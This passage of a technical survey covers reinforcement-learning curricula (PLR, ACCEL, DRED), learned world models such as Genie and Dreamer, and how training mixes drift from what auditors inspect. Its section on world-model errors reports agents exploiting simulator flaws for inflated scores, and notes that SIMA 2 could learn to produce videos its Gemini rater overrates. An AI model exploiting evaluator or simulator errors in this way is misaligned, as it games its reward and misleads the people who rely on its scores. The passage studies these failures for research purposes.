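| Completed 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Completed 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always completed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three practical scores miss the route that can be completed but that the agent has never completed, even though it has the highest regret. MaxMC matches true regret everywhere else, and positive value loss equals learnability.

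These matches depend on accurate predictions. Suppose instead that the agent predicts 0.8 on every icy route. A route with a collapsed bridge, which got 0.8 under the original value loss, gets 0 from the positive value loss and −0.8 from MaxMC, so both estimates correct that overly high score. But the positive value loss gives 0.2 to a route the agent always completes and only 0.1 to one it completes half the time, so it ranks the mastered route above the one where the agent has more to learn. MaxMC gives both routes 0.2, so it ranks them equally.

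This could explain why the PLR buffers that Rutherford and colleagues examined held so many levels the agent had already mastered. Both estimates also correlated poorly with learnability, but that alone would not show that they measure regret badly, since true regret also ranks a route with a 10% success rate far above one with 50%. The mastered levels are better evidence of a failure, because true regret would have ranked them last.

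### ACCEL edits levels and tests the results

Random search becomes less effective as levels get more complex. If a generator scatters 60 wall blocks at random over 13 by 13 tiles, the chance that it fills any particular set of 20 tiles, such as the walls of one long corridor, is about one in 11 billion. PLR can't replay that corridor unless the generator happens to produce it.

Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore let the curriculum build on what it has already found. Their method, ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), starts from robust PLR and adds an editing step:

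1. The agent replays a high-scoring level from the buffer and learns from it.
2. An editor makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing blocks in a maze.
3. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the algorithm computes its positive value loss.
4. If the score is high enough, the edited level enters the buffer, where the agent can train on it and the editor can change it again.

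The method relies on the assumption that small changes to a level change its regret only a little. If so, slightly edited versions of a useful level are likely to be useful too, and the corridor can grow a few blocks at a time. Each intermediate version must have high regret for the current agent, so the levels become harder as the agent improves.

ACCEL creates levels far outside its generator's usual output. In the maze experiments, PLR's generator placed between 0 and 60 blocks at random, while ACCEL started from empty rooms, so every wall in its training mazes came from an edit. An auditor who sampled ACCEL's starting generator would see only an agent, a goal and a bare floor in every sample. The amplification ratio of "dead end behind a wall" would be undefined, because the feature's frequency in the generator's output is zero.

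Parker-Holder and colleagues plotted the number of blocks and the length of the shortest solution over 20,000 updates, or about 350 million steps. Both rose quickly with ACCEL and ended significantly higher than with the other methods. The same happened on a 7 by 7 grid where touching lava ends the episode. The random generator placed up to 20 lava tiles, and ACCEL again began with none, but its levels soon contained more lava than those of any other method.

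ACCEL's clearest measure of difficulty comes from a simulated two-legged robot walking over rough ground. A terrain counts as extremely challenging if it meets three thresholds from earlier work on POET, a method that evolves terrains together with a population of agents: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide and a roughness of at least 4.5. Meeting two makes it very challenging, meeting one makes it challenging, and meeting none makes it easy. Over 50,000 updates, extremely challenging terrains took up a growing share of ACCEL's buffer. ACCEL does not directly reward high stumps or wide gaps, so the rise came entirely from its search for high scores.

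The agents also benefited. The table gives their average success rates on terrains they had not trained on, over ten runs per method. ALP-GMM is an earlier curriculum that tracks how fast the agent is improving in different regions of the parameter space.

| Test terrain | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Mixed obstacles ("Hardcore") | 21% | 20% | 65% |
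| Extremely challenging | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL also did best on mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, which are much larger than the training mazes. Its agents solved 53% of them, compared with 25% for PLR. The successful agents roughly followed a wall on their left, a strategy that works in any maze whose walls are all connected.

Adding editing to PLR while keeping its random starting levels improved performance in both mazes and walking. Switching to simple starting levels then helped mainly in walking. So most of the gain in mazes came from editing, which makes the training levels differ from the generator's output.

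### Language models can edit the rules too

*Dreaming in Code* applies the same idea to levels written as programs. The language model Qwen3-235B writes them for Craftax, a survival game with a procedurally generated world. The player has to gather resources and craft equipment before fighting stronger enemies. Each program can set the player's starting inventory, place workstations and enemies, change how combat works and choose the goal. In ordinary Craftax, the random seed controls only the layout of the terrain.

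*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* scores each level by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate, and cites the poor correlation between regret estimates and learnability as its reason. The score ranks the old levels that PLR replays and helps choose the parent from which the language model writes each new level. A level can become a parent only if the agent succeeds on it at least half the time but succeeds less than a quarter of the time on every level already derived from it. Among these candidates, the chance of selection is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so a level with a 50% success rate is nearly three times as likely to be chosen as one with a 90% success rate.

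The language model receives the parent level's description and the agent's success rates on that level and on the normal game. In one case, the agent had learned to make iron armour in a level with workstations and plenty of resources nearby. The model wrote a new version without this help and with a larger goal. The average success rate across the levels in training stayed near 50% throughout the period the researchers plotted.

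A success rate measures ability only if the agent is trying to reach the goal. Craftax gives many small rewards for eating and collecting things, so an agent could ignore a level's goal and still score well. The researchers therefore added a bonus for completing the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent return on the normal game. Without the bonus, a level the agent ignored would have looked the same as one that was too hard.

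After 2 billion steps, the agents had an average return of 48.55 on unseen Craftax worlds, against 41.59 for the best alternative, over eight runs each. They beat a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and a gnome archer in 11%, while every other method scored 0% on both. Choosing parents at random instead of by learnability score reduced the return only to 46.44, but success against each gnome fell below 1%. The score thus mattered most for skills with a long chain of prerequisites.

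In another ablation, the researchers removed the parent level and the agent's results from the prompt, so the language model wrote levels from a fixed description of the game. This is close to how an auditor would sample the generator on its own. Agents trained on those levels scored 41.12, no better than agents trained without a curriculum. The useful levels depended on prompts that existed only during training, and an auditor would need those prompts to sample from the same distribution.

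Like the value loss, learnability overrates levels that depend on chance, because *p* can stay near 0.5 there forever. The paper suggests also measuring how quickly the success rate changes, which would be zero on such a level.

### An agent can master the wrong levels

All these methods rely on the assumption that a level worth training on is also one the developers care about. Garcin and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when this is false, and extended the study in the final version, *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024).

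One study built 512 MiniGrid levels in which an agent has to find a hidden goal. The agent sees only two tiles to each side and four ahead. Green moss is denser near the goal, and orange lava is denser away from it. Stepping on lava ends the episode without a reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent got there. The best strategy on these levels is to follow the moss and avoid the lava.

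The simulator can also build levels where the moss doesn't indicate where the goal is, or where it grows away from the goal. These levels may be solvable, but they reward a different strategy. The researchers wanted the agent to learn the strategy for the 512 intended levels and apply it to 2,048 unseen levels of the same kind.

Two baselines trained only on the 512 levels, one with uniform sampling and one with PLR. Three others generated their own levels: domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL. In the first version, Garcin and colleagues say the random generator for these three chose the start and goal at random and scattered up to 60 moss, wall or lava tiles. It had no rule linking moss to the goal. A variant called ACCEL-D started with the 512 intended levels in its buffer and edited them. Every method trained the same kind of agent for 27,000 updates, with five runs each in the final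 version.

To measure how the levels shifted, the researchers recorded how often each tile type appeared at each distance from the goal. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare these frequencies in the levels the curriculum was drawing with those in the 512 originals. This standard measure of how much two distributions differ is 0 when they are identical. The shift appeared early in training and then stayed fairly stable.

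For the effect on the agent, Garcin and colleagues defined the over-generalisation gap, which the final version renames the shift-induced gap, or ShiftGap:

$$
\mathrm{OverGap}(\pi) \;=\; \sum_{\ell\in\Lambda} P_\Lambda(\ell)\,V_\ell(\pi) \;-\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\ell\in X} V_\ell(\pi)
$$

Λ is the buffer, *P*Λ(ℓ) is the probability that the curriculum draws level ℓ from it, and *X* is the set of 512 intended levels. The formula subtracts the agent's average return on the intended levels from its average return on its own curriculum. A large positive gap means the agent does well on the levels it trains on but poorly on the intended ones.

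| Method | Shift in level parameters | Return on the 512 intended levels | Return on unseen intended levels | Over-generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0 |
| PLR | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.68 | −0.07 ± 0.14 |
| Domain randomization | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.16 ± 0.20 |
| Robust PLR | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.18 ± 0.45 |
| ACCEL | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.66 ± 0.17 |
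| ACCEL-D | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.25 ± 0.16 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. ACCEL shows most clearly that an agent can learn to do well on its own curriculum and still do poorly on the intended levels. Its agent's average return on the 512 intended levels was only 0.27, and it reached the goal in 34% of them. Adding the gap to that return gives an average of about 0.93 on its own curriculum, the same return that uniform sampling achieved on the 512 levels.

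The gap for ACCEL-D is smaller but also clearly positive. Its buffer contained only intended levels when training began, so an inspection at that point would have found consistent moss and lava in every level, but random edits soon broke the pattern. For domain randomization and robust PLR, the gaps vary too much between runs to tell whether the agents learned a different skill or learned little.

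The usual generalisation gap, the return on the training set minus the return on unseen levels, would not have revealed the failure. ACCEL's gap was −0.02 when computed from the 512 intended levels, which looks excellent, but it was small because the agent did equally badly on both sets.

The over-generalisation gap compares returns on different levels, so it is meaningful only if those returns are comparable. It also grows when a curriculum's levels are easier or have shorter paths to the goal. ACCEL's low success rate on the intended levels shows that its problem was real, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.66 gap comes from an easier curriculum.

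A large shift in the level mix also doesn't always harm the agent. PLR and ACCEL-D both have a measured shift of 0.29, yet PLR's agent does as well on the intended levels as the one trained with uniform sampling. PLR only changed how often the agent played each of the 512 levels, and moss still pointed to the goal in all of them. Reweighting can harm the agent in other ways. In curriculum-induced covariate shift, for example, a changed mix misleads the agent about something it can't observe.

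Reweighting alone did produce an over-generalisation gap in Miner, a Procgen game. Garcin and colleagues found that PLR's agent scored 11.3 on the training levels, against 12.6 with uniform sampling. On the levels that PLR favoured, its agent's score was in line with the uniform-sampling score. The over-generalisation gap accounted for the difference within measurement error. Giving PLR more training levels did not raise its test score.

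### Generating levels like the intended ones

DRED, or data-regularised environment design, still searches for useful levels but restricts what the generator can produce. Garcin and colleagues fitted a variational autoencoder to the 512 intended levels. This neural network compresses each level into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the level from them. To make a new level, DRED blends the numbers from two of the original levels and decodes the result. The new level should have features of both, including the link between moss and the goal.

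The agent then plays each new level without learning from it. The level enters the buffer only if the agent solves it at least once and its value loss exceeds the lowest among the generated levels already there. Training uses only levels drawn from the buffer. At first, all draws come from the 512 originals. The share of draws open to generated levels then rises steadily throughout training, because the researchers found unintended levels most harmful early on.

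DRED's shift was 0.11, the lowest of any method that changed the mix, and its over-generalisation gap was 0.00 ± 0.04. Its agents got 0.82 on the unseen intended levels, about 1.2 times the best baseline. The success rates show how the advantage grew on less familiar levels:

| Test levels | DRED | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen intended levels | 95% | 79% (PLR) |
| Edge cases with less moss or more lava | 87% | 46% (domain randomization) |
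| Levels nine times as large | 46% | 16% (domain randomization) |

To separate the effect of the generator from that of the mixing schedule, the researchers replaced DRED's autoencoder with ACCEL's random edits and kept everything else. This version scored 0.77 on the unseen levels, against 0.49 for ACCEL-D, though the two differ only in how they mix original and edited levels over time. Using the autoencoder instead raised the score to 0.82. In these experiments, training on enough intended levels early on therefore mattered more than how the new ones were made.

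The study has clear limits. Garcin and colleagues designed a small grid-world task in which many solvable levels contradict the intended strategy, which is the worst case for methods that explore all levels. In the first version, they also took the competing methods' settings from earlier experiments instead of tuning them for this task. The results show that the problem can be severe and that an agent's returns during training may not reveal it, but they don't show how often it arises elsewhere.

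### Are regret-seeking methods meant to do well on one set of levels?

Defenders of regret-seeking methods can reply that the test was unfair. Robust PLR and ACCEL are designed for robustness across every solvable level the simulator can build, not for the best average on one target set. Garcin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work treats all solvable levels as part of the task. From that point of view, an agent that relies on moss has learned a shortcut, and a level where moss leads away from the goal helps correct it. The careful driver in the earlier example also scores worse on the generator's mix, as intended.

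The reply justifies some loss on the intended levels, but probably not the loss that Garcin and colleagues measured. The 512 levels are solvable, so a robust agent should do well on them. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe the student at equilibrium as capable of solving all solvable environments, but ACCEL's agent solved about a third of the 512. This is probably because training was still far from equilibrium, or because the positive value loss did not lead the search to levels with high regret. Either way, the guarantee is of little use in a real run.

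The choice between DRED and ACCEL depends largely on whether developers can specify the levels they want. DRED needs a set of examples from the intended distribution, while ACCEL needs only a simulator and a way to edit levels. *Dreaming in Code* invents levels freely but spends 20% of its simulation steps on the unmodified game that the agent has to play, partly to prevent this kind of shift.

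## How does the agent's own behaviour change what it sees?

A curriculum sets which level the agent plays next, but the agent's actions determine which parts of that level end up in its training data. Two agents can therefore play the same levels equally often and collect very different data. In the formula for the training mix, the agent's actions determine *n*(*s*, ℓ), the number of steps an episode spends in a situation, and *L*(ℓ), the length of the episode. Together these give the policy's state occupancy, the share of its steps spent in each situation.

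*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an experiment in which the game and the tasks stayed the same and only the agent changed. SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent, built on the Gemini language model, that plays 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. The researchers put it in ASKA, a survival game absent from its earlier training, and gave it a fixed list of tasks such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. A separate Gemini model rated each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 then trained on its own rated attempts. At first it scored at least 50, the mark for success, on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and had learned to find a rain collector and a workshop hut. Recordings of its later attempts probably show far more rain collectors than recordings of its early ones.

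### Failing early and staying longer

An agent that fails early doesn't see the later parts of a level. Suppose an icy bridge lies 50 steps into a route and a beginner has a 10% chance of crashing at each step. It reaches the bridge in 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of its drives. If practice cuts the risk to 1% per step, it reaches the bridge in 61%. The bridge is then more than 100 times as common in the agent's experience, only because the agent drives better on the road before it.

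Failure can also make an episode longer. If the simulator lets a stranded car spin its wheels until a time limit of 100 steps, a driver who hits the kerb at step 10 adds 90 steps at the kerb to the data. How much of the early training data shows a beginner's mistakes therefore depends on the rule that ends an episode, which an auditor can't see in a picture of the level.

A long episode contributes more steps to the training data than a short one, and this matters most when the extra steps are in places only a skilled agent can reach.

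### A room that only a skilled agent finds

Suppose a generator makes two kinds of world. In 90% of worlds, every episode lasts 100 steps. The other 10% contain a hidden room, which a trained agent finds in 60% of its episodes there. An episode in these worlds lasts 300 steps if the agent finds the room, with 200 of them spent inside it, and 100 steps if it doesn't. There is no curriculum, so the agent plays the two kinds of world in the proportions the generator makes them.

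In the hidden-room worlds, an episode lasts 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 100 = 220 steps on average, and the agent spends 0.6 × 200 = 120 of them in the room. The room's share of all training steps is

$$
\frac{0.1 \times 120}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 220} = \frac{12}{112} \approx 10.7\%
$$

An auditor plays worlds from the same generator but finds the room in only 1% of episodes in the hidden-room worlds. With the same episode lengths, the auditor spends 0.2 / 100.2, or about 0.2%, of all steps in the room. The amplification ratio is about 54, even though both players had the same worlds in the same proportions. The table shows how the room's share of steps grows with the player's skill.

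| How often the player finds the room, where there is one | Average episode length in those worlds | Room's share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 0% |
| 1% (the auditor) | 102 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 120 | 2.0% |
| 60% (the trained agent) | 220 | 10.7% |
| Always | 300 | 16.7% |

The auditor enters the room in only one of every 1,000 episodes on average, so it has a 37% chance of never entering it in 1,000 episodes. A curriculum would make the difference larger. If prioritized level replay raised hidden-room worlds to half of all episodes, the trained agent would spend 37.5% of its steps in the room.

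Recordings of human testers don't reliably show what the agent would see. The SIMA Team asked people with no experience of ASKA or Minecraft to attempt some of the same tasks as its agent. When people failed, it was more often because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored poorly. So even where people and the agent have similar success rates, their recordings could show different places.

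### Learned world models generate the level as the agent acts

With a procedural generator, the auditor in this example can avoid the problem because the whole level exists as data before anyone plays it. The auditor can print the maps and find that 10% of worlds contain a hidden room, although the maps don't show how much time the agent spends there.

A learned world model has no such map. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes one that turns a text prompt into a world that a user can navigate at 24 frames per second. Google later released it to the public as Project Genie, where sessions last at most 60 seconds, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers*. At Genie 3's frame rate, a 60-second session has 1,440 frames, so an auditor who inspects only the first frame of each such session sees less than 0.1% of what the model generates.

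The other frames depend on the agent's actions. With only four possible actions and one choice per second, a 60-second session has 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible action sequences. Many of them lead to similar views, but there are too many to play them all and find the ones that don't. The prompt also doesn't have to mention the agent's task. According to The Decoder's report on Genie 3, the simulation has no information about the agent's goals and responds only to its actions. Two agents with different goals could therefore start from the same prompt and end up in largely different worlds.

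In one early system, a single action could replace the player's surroundings. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison (2024) noted in *Genie 2* that whenever the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model replaced the location with a new one. An agent that often looked down would have trained in many more places than one that looked ahead. Newer models keep a scene consistent for longer, but the problem remains. news.at's *Genie 4* reports that Google DeepMind lists drifting details and objects as a weakness of its latest model, especially in long sessions or after several changes to the world.

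Researchers who compare world models often fix the actions in advance. The benchmark *WorldRoamBench* (2026) gives each model the same first frame and the same script of movement commands, then scores the resulting video. It ranks Genie 3 first for physics and memory in first-person worlds but eighth for how well it follows the commanded actions. Fixed scripts make the comparison fair, but they cover only the places the scripts lead to. A policy that has learned to look for reward will go elsewhere and may find weaknesses that the scripts missed.

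Tasks can also depend on where the agent has got to. In SIMA 2's full self-improvement set-up, a Gemini model watches the running game and proposes tasks that seem achievable from the current state. The agent can therefore get a crafting task when it is next to a workshop, but not when it is lost in the woods. The SIMA Team say that changing this model's prompt changes the tasks and therefore the data, and that the model can use the agent's test results to focus on weak skills. When SIMA 2 struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, the model gave it more practice there. An auditor who sampled tasks only at the start of each game would miss that practice.

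### When the model is wrong in the agent's favour

No world model is perfect, and some of its errors make a bad plan look good. Let *J*(π) be the return that policy π would get in the real environment, and *e*(π) the amount by which the world model overstates it. An agent that trains inside the model tries to maximize

$$
\hat{J}(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)
$$

Training therefore rewards the agent both for real skill and for finding errors in the model that raise its score. Suppose careful driving earns 0.8 both in reality and in the model. The model was trained on few crashes, so a simulated car that hits one particular barrier at speed passes straight through it and takes a shortcut. Driving at the barrier earns 0.2 in reality but 1.0 in the model, so the agent learns to aim for it.

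An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this. If only one recorded drive in 1,000 comes near the barrier, the model can still predict almost everything in the recordings correctly. After training, though, the agent heads for the barrier on every drive, so its policy has shifted the training distribution to where the model is least reliable.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported this kind of behaviour in *World Models* (2018), which the survey *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) credits with showing that an agent could learn from "dreamed" trajectories. In one experiment, the agent had to dodge fireballs in a game based on Doom, and its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on recordings of random play, then trained the agent entirely inside it. Some agents learned to move in ways that kept the model's monsters from ever firing or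 made fireballs vanish as they began to form, but neither method worked in the real game.

They made the model's predictions more random so that the agent could not rely on a particular error. At the lowest level of randomness, agents scored 2,086 inside the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 of an agent that acted at random. The gap between the model and the real game overstates how much the agents exploited the model's errors, because this version of the model produced hardly any fireballs, whatever the agent did. At a higher level of randomness, agents scored 918 inside the model and 1,092 in the real game. With still more randomness, the real score fell to 753.

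*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) gives an idea of how much a model's errors can harm an agent's performance. It presents Agima, a single model that proposes an action, generates an image of the result and uses the image to choose its next action. The researchers trained Agima on simple versions of four tasks and tested it on harder versions, giving it a real image only after every five actions. They then replaced the images it had generated with other images and changed nothing else.

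| Images Agima plans with | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze2D | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| The true result of each proposed action | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |
| The last real image, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |

Replacing the generated images with true ones raised the success rate by 29 to 44 percentage points in three tasks, but by only 3 points in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Errors in the generated images therefore made many plans fail. The test doesn't show that Agima sought out errors in its favour, since a wrong image can make a plan fail even if the error didn't draw the agent to that plan. Detecting exploitation would require checking whether the plans that look best in the model are also the ones whose value it overstates most.

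The second stage of Agima's training, reinforcement learning, gives it little incentive to exploit such errors. The agent plans with generated images, but the researchers carry out its chosen actions in the real environment and reward only real success. This stage also changed which futures the agent generated. In the first stage, it had learned from examples to compare complete plans side by side. After the second, without new examples of how to plan, it generated one plan and tried another only if the first seemed likely to fail.

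### Past behaviour can decide where imagined episodes begin

Imagined episodes are usually short, because errors build up as the model predicts further ahead. The choice of starting state therefore has a large effect on what the agent sees. In the Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020, the starting states come from the agent's own history:

1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores what happens.
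2. The world model learns from sequences in this store.
3. The agent imagines new episodes, typically 15 steps long, starting from states in the stored sequences.
4. The policy learns from the imagined episodes, and the agent returns to the real environment with it.

Suppose the hidden room is 100 steps from the entrance. A 15-step imagined episode that starts at the entrance can't reach it. But once the agent has actually visited the room, the store contains states from inside it, and imagined episodes can start there. An auditor who inspected only the first frame of each level couldn't know that episodes can start inside the room.

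The store also reflects older policies. Suppose half of its steps date from before the agent discovered the room, and the agent spent 10.7% of the other half inside. If training draws starting states evenly from the store, about 5.4% of imagined episodes begin in the room, although the current policy spends twice that share of its real steps there. Conversely, if the agent stops driving into the car park, imagined episodes keep starting there until the old recordings leave the store.

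The mix of imagined training data depends on where earlier policies went and what the current policy does in the next few steps. An auditor needs the stored experience to reconstruct where earlier policies went, and a record of the generated frames to see what the current policy does.

### Imagined Autocurricula puts a curriculum on top

Güzel and colleagues broke this feedback loop by taking starting states from a fixed set of recordings, to which the agent added nothing. They then used PLR to choose among these states. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps on 200 levels. A third of the trajectories came from fully trained agents, a third from agents about half as good and a third from random play. So even before the curriculum started, the starting states depended on the behaviour of those other agents as well as on Procgen's level generator.

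Their world model is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. It generates each new 64 by 64 pixel frame in five stages, based on the four previous frames and actions. A second network predicts the reward and whether the episode has ended. It makes ten predictions, and the agent trains on their average. Averaging reduces an error that appears in only one prediction, but not one that appears in all ten. The researchers trained both networks on the recordings, froze them and then trained the agent for 5 million steps without interacting with the real games.

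PLR's buffer holds only starting states and episode lengths, which range from 5 to 22 steps. The current policy chooses the actions in each replay, so the same entry can lead to a different place later in training. Varying the length makes it harder for the agent to exploit a fixed episode length.

The main text and the appendix differ on what the agent trained on. According to the main text, half of the training iterations use starting states that PLR picks for their positive surprises, and half use random states and lengths. In the appendix's pseudocode, random episodes only refresh the buffer, and the agent trains only on data from the buffer. This data consists of complete stored trajectories rather than new ones generated with the current policy. If a kind of starting state made up 1% of the recordings and 40% of PLR's choices, it would begin 20.5% of training episodes under the main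 text's account but 40% under the appendix's. An auditor would need the code or the training logs to know which figure is right.

The researchers tested the trained agents on unseen levels of the real games, with three runs per game. The table gives average returns. The last column compares the curriculum with training in the same world model on random starting states and lengths.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random episodes | World model with PLR | Gain over random episodes |
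|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 | 16% |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 | 19% |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 | 41% |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 | 17% |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 | 28% |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 33% |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 | 23% |

Training on random episodes in the world model did about as well as the best method without a world model. Almost all of the improvement over that method came from choosing which imagined episodes the agent trained on, with an average gain of 25% over random episodes. Returns were measured in the real games, so the agent can't have earned them by exploiting errors in the model. Each game had only three runs, but the gain in every game is well above the reported variation between runs.

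Güzel and colleagues interpret PLR's late shift to longer episodes in CoinRun as a curriculum that moves on to harder, longer problems as the agent improves. The agent's returns on the chosen episodes also fell relative to the random ones at that point, which fits their interpretation. According to the appendix, the chosen episodes were up to 2.4 times as long as the random ones in some games. This is hard to reconcile with the limits of 5 and 22 steps, because even 22-step episodes are only 1.6 times as long as the average episode in an even draw. The 2.4 figure may include random episodes that ended early.

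The scoring rule may also have contributed to the shift. With the paper's settings, a 22-step episode scores about 2.8 times as high as a 5-step episode if both have the same small positive surprise at every step. If the only surprise comes at the end, the rule favours short episodes. The rule stayed the same throughout training, so it can't explain why the shift came late unless the pattern of surprises changed as the agent learned.

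Whatever its cause, the shift changes the training mix in two ways. If chosen episodes last 20 steps on average and random ones 13.5, equal numbers of each mean that about 60% of the steps come from chosen episodes. Longer episodes also take the agent further from the recorded starting state, so a larger share of its training frames depends on the model's earlier predictions.

### Have agents trained in worlds made from a prompt?

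Each world model in these experiments imitates a particular game or task. Models such as Genie, by contrast, can generate a new world from a text or image prompt. Google DeepMind has long presented these models as training environments, and its announcement of Genie 2 described worlds "for training and evaluating embodied agents" (Google DeepMind, 2024).

At least one agent has since trained in such worlds. The SIMA Team first tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds after training it only in video games and research environments. In a separate experiment, they used urban Genie 3 worlds for training and natural ones for testing. SIMA 2 attempted tasks in the urban worlds, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Gemini rated these attempts, and SIMA 2 then trained on them. Its ratings rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more out of 100, and on most of the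 tasks in the natural worlds.

The team calls this a "first preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside a universal world model. Most of the tasks involved navigation, and Genie 3 also generated the test worlds, so the experiment doesn't show that the skills would carry over to the physical world. An agent could learn to exploit Genie 3's errors, and also to produce videos that Gemini rates too highly. The team had adjusted the rating instructions to match human preferences on a small set of trajectories, which makes inflated ratings less likely but doesn't rule them out.

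Evidence from later systems is weaker. In February 2026, Waymo presented a driving simulator based on Genie 3 that can generate rare events such as tornadoes or an elephant on the road. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, engineers can use it to test whether Waymo's driving software could have handled a situation differently. The company says such simulations prepare the software for complex situations, but that does not mean a driving policy learned inside the model.

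Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports the company's claim that its worlds could train agents like SIMA. It also describes an experiment that used Genie 4 for planning and testing. A Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, so that researchers could rehearse a task before trying it on a real robot. Scenes in Genie 4 stay consistent for up to two minutes, which the newspaper considers short for a long training run.

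## When does a shifted training mix change what the agent learns?

A curriculum and the agent's own behaviour can make icy roads far more common in training than in the generator's output. That doesn't necessarily change how the trained agent drives. If the agent can see ice, it will slow down whether ice covers one road in ten or one in two. But if it can't, it has to choose a speed based on how common ice seemed in training.

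*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this kind of change curriculum-induced covariate shift. A covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a model trains on and the inputs it receives later. The researchers measure the shift against the ground-truth distribution, which is how often each kind of level occurs where the agent will be used. A generator matches this distribution only if its developers designed it to do so.

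### What the agent can work out from its history

Suppose, as before, that a fast driver earns 1.0 on a dry road and 0.1 on an icy one, while a careful driver earns 0.8 and 0.5. If the agent can see ice, its best policy is to drive fast on dry roads and carefully on icy ones, however common each kind is. If it can't see ice, it has to drive the same way on every road, and driving fast is better only if less than a third of the roads are icy.

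When 10% of roads are icy, as in the generator's mix, driving fast earns more than driving carefully (0.91 against 0.77). If the curriculum raises the icy share to half, driving carefully earns more (0.65 against 0.55). An agent that learns perfectly from this curriculum will therefore drive carefully, and in use it will earn 0.77 instead of 0.91.

The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. Let *h* be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. The probability that it is on level ℓ is

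$$
P(\ell \mid h) \;=\; \frac{w(\ell)\,P(h\mid \ell)}{\sum_{k} w(k)\,P(h\mid k)}
$$

where *w*(ℓ) is the share of episodes on ℓ, as in the formula for the training mix, and *P*(*h* | ℓ) is the probability of that history on ℓ. The best decision is the one with the highest average return over all levels, weighted by these probabilities. The curriculum affects the decision only through *w*, and *w* drops out when two conditions hold:

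- **The history reveals the level.** If *h* could have happened on only one level, every other term in the sum is zero. The *w*(ℓ) above the line then cancels the one below it, and the probability is 1.
- **The curriculum covers the level.** If *w*(ℓ) is zero, nothing cancels, and the agent has never trained on a level it will meet in use.

The original proof also required the history to be certain on the true level. Jiang corrects this in his thesis, where the history only has to be possible on that level and impossible on all others. In practice an even weaker condition is enough, because the agent doesn't need to tell apart levels that require the same actions.

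A feature that the history leaves uncertain is an aleatoric parameter. Whether the uncertainty matters can change from one moment to the next. Suppose fog covers 80% of icy roads and 20% of dry ones, and the agent can see the fog but not the ice:

| What the agent sees | Chance of ice if 10% of roads are icy | Chance of ice if 50% of roads are icy |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 31%, so drive fast | 80%, so drive carefully |
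| No fog | 3%, so drive fast | 20%, so drive fast |

The shift from 10% to 50% changes the best decision only in fog. If the agent then skids and learns that the whole road is icy, the shares no longer matter for the rest of the drive, as long as the agent can remember the skid.

This probably explains part of ACCEL's failure in the mazes with moss and lava, where random edits changed what the moss revealed about a goal the agent usually couldn't see. The problem does not arise when the agent observes the goal directly, such as in a written instruction.

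### The right fruit is hidden

The researchers tested the theory in a dungeon game where the agent passes through up to eight rooms, kicking down a locked door to leave each one. In the last room it has to eat either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and nothing in the level shows which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10 and the wrong fruit earns nothing.

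The apple is correct on 70% of levels. An agent that reaches the last room can therefore expect 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 from always eating the apple and 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 from always eating the banana. The banana is the better choice even though it is usually wrong. If *q* is the apple's share, the two choices are equally good when

$$
3q = 10(1-q), \qquad q = \tfrac{10}{13} \approx 77\%
$$

A curriculum that raises the apple's share from 70% to 80% therefore makes the apple the best choice in training. A teacher that selects levels with high regret will raise that share if the agent always eats the banana, because the agent then has a regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels. When the agent switches to apples, its regret becomes 10 on every banana level, and the teacher goes back to selecting those.

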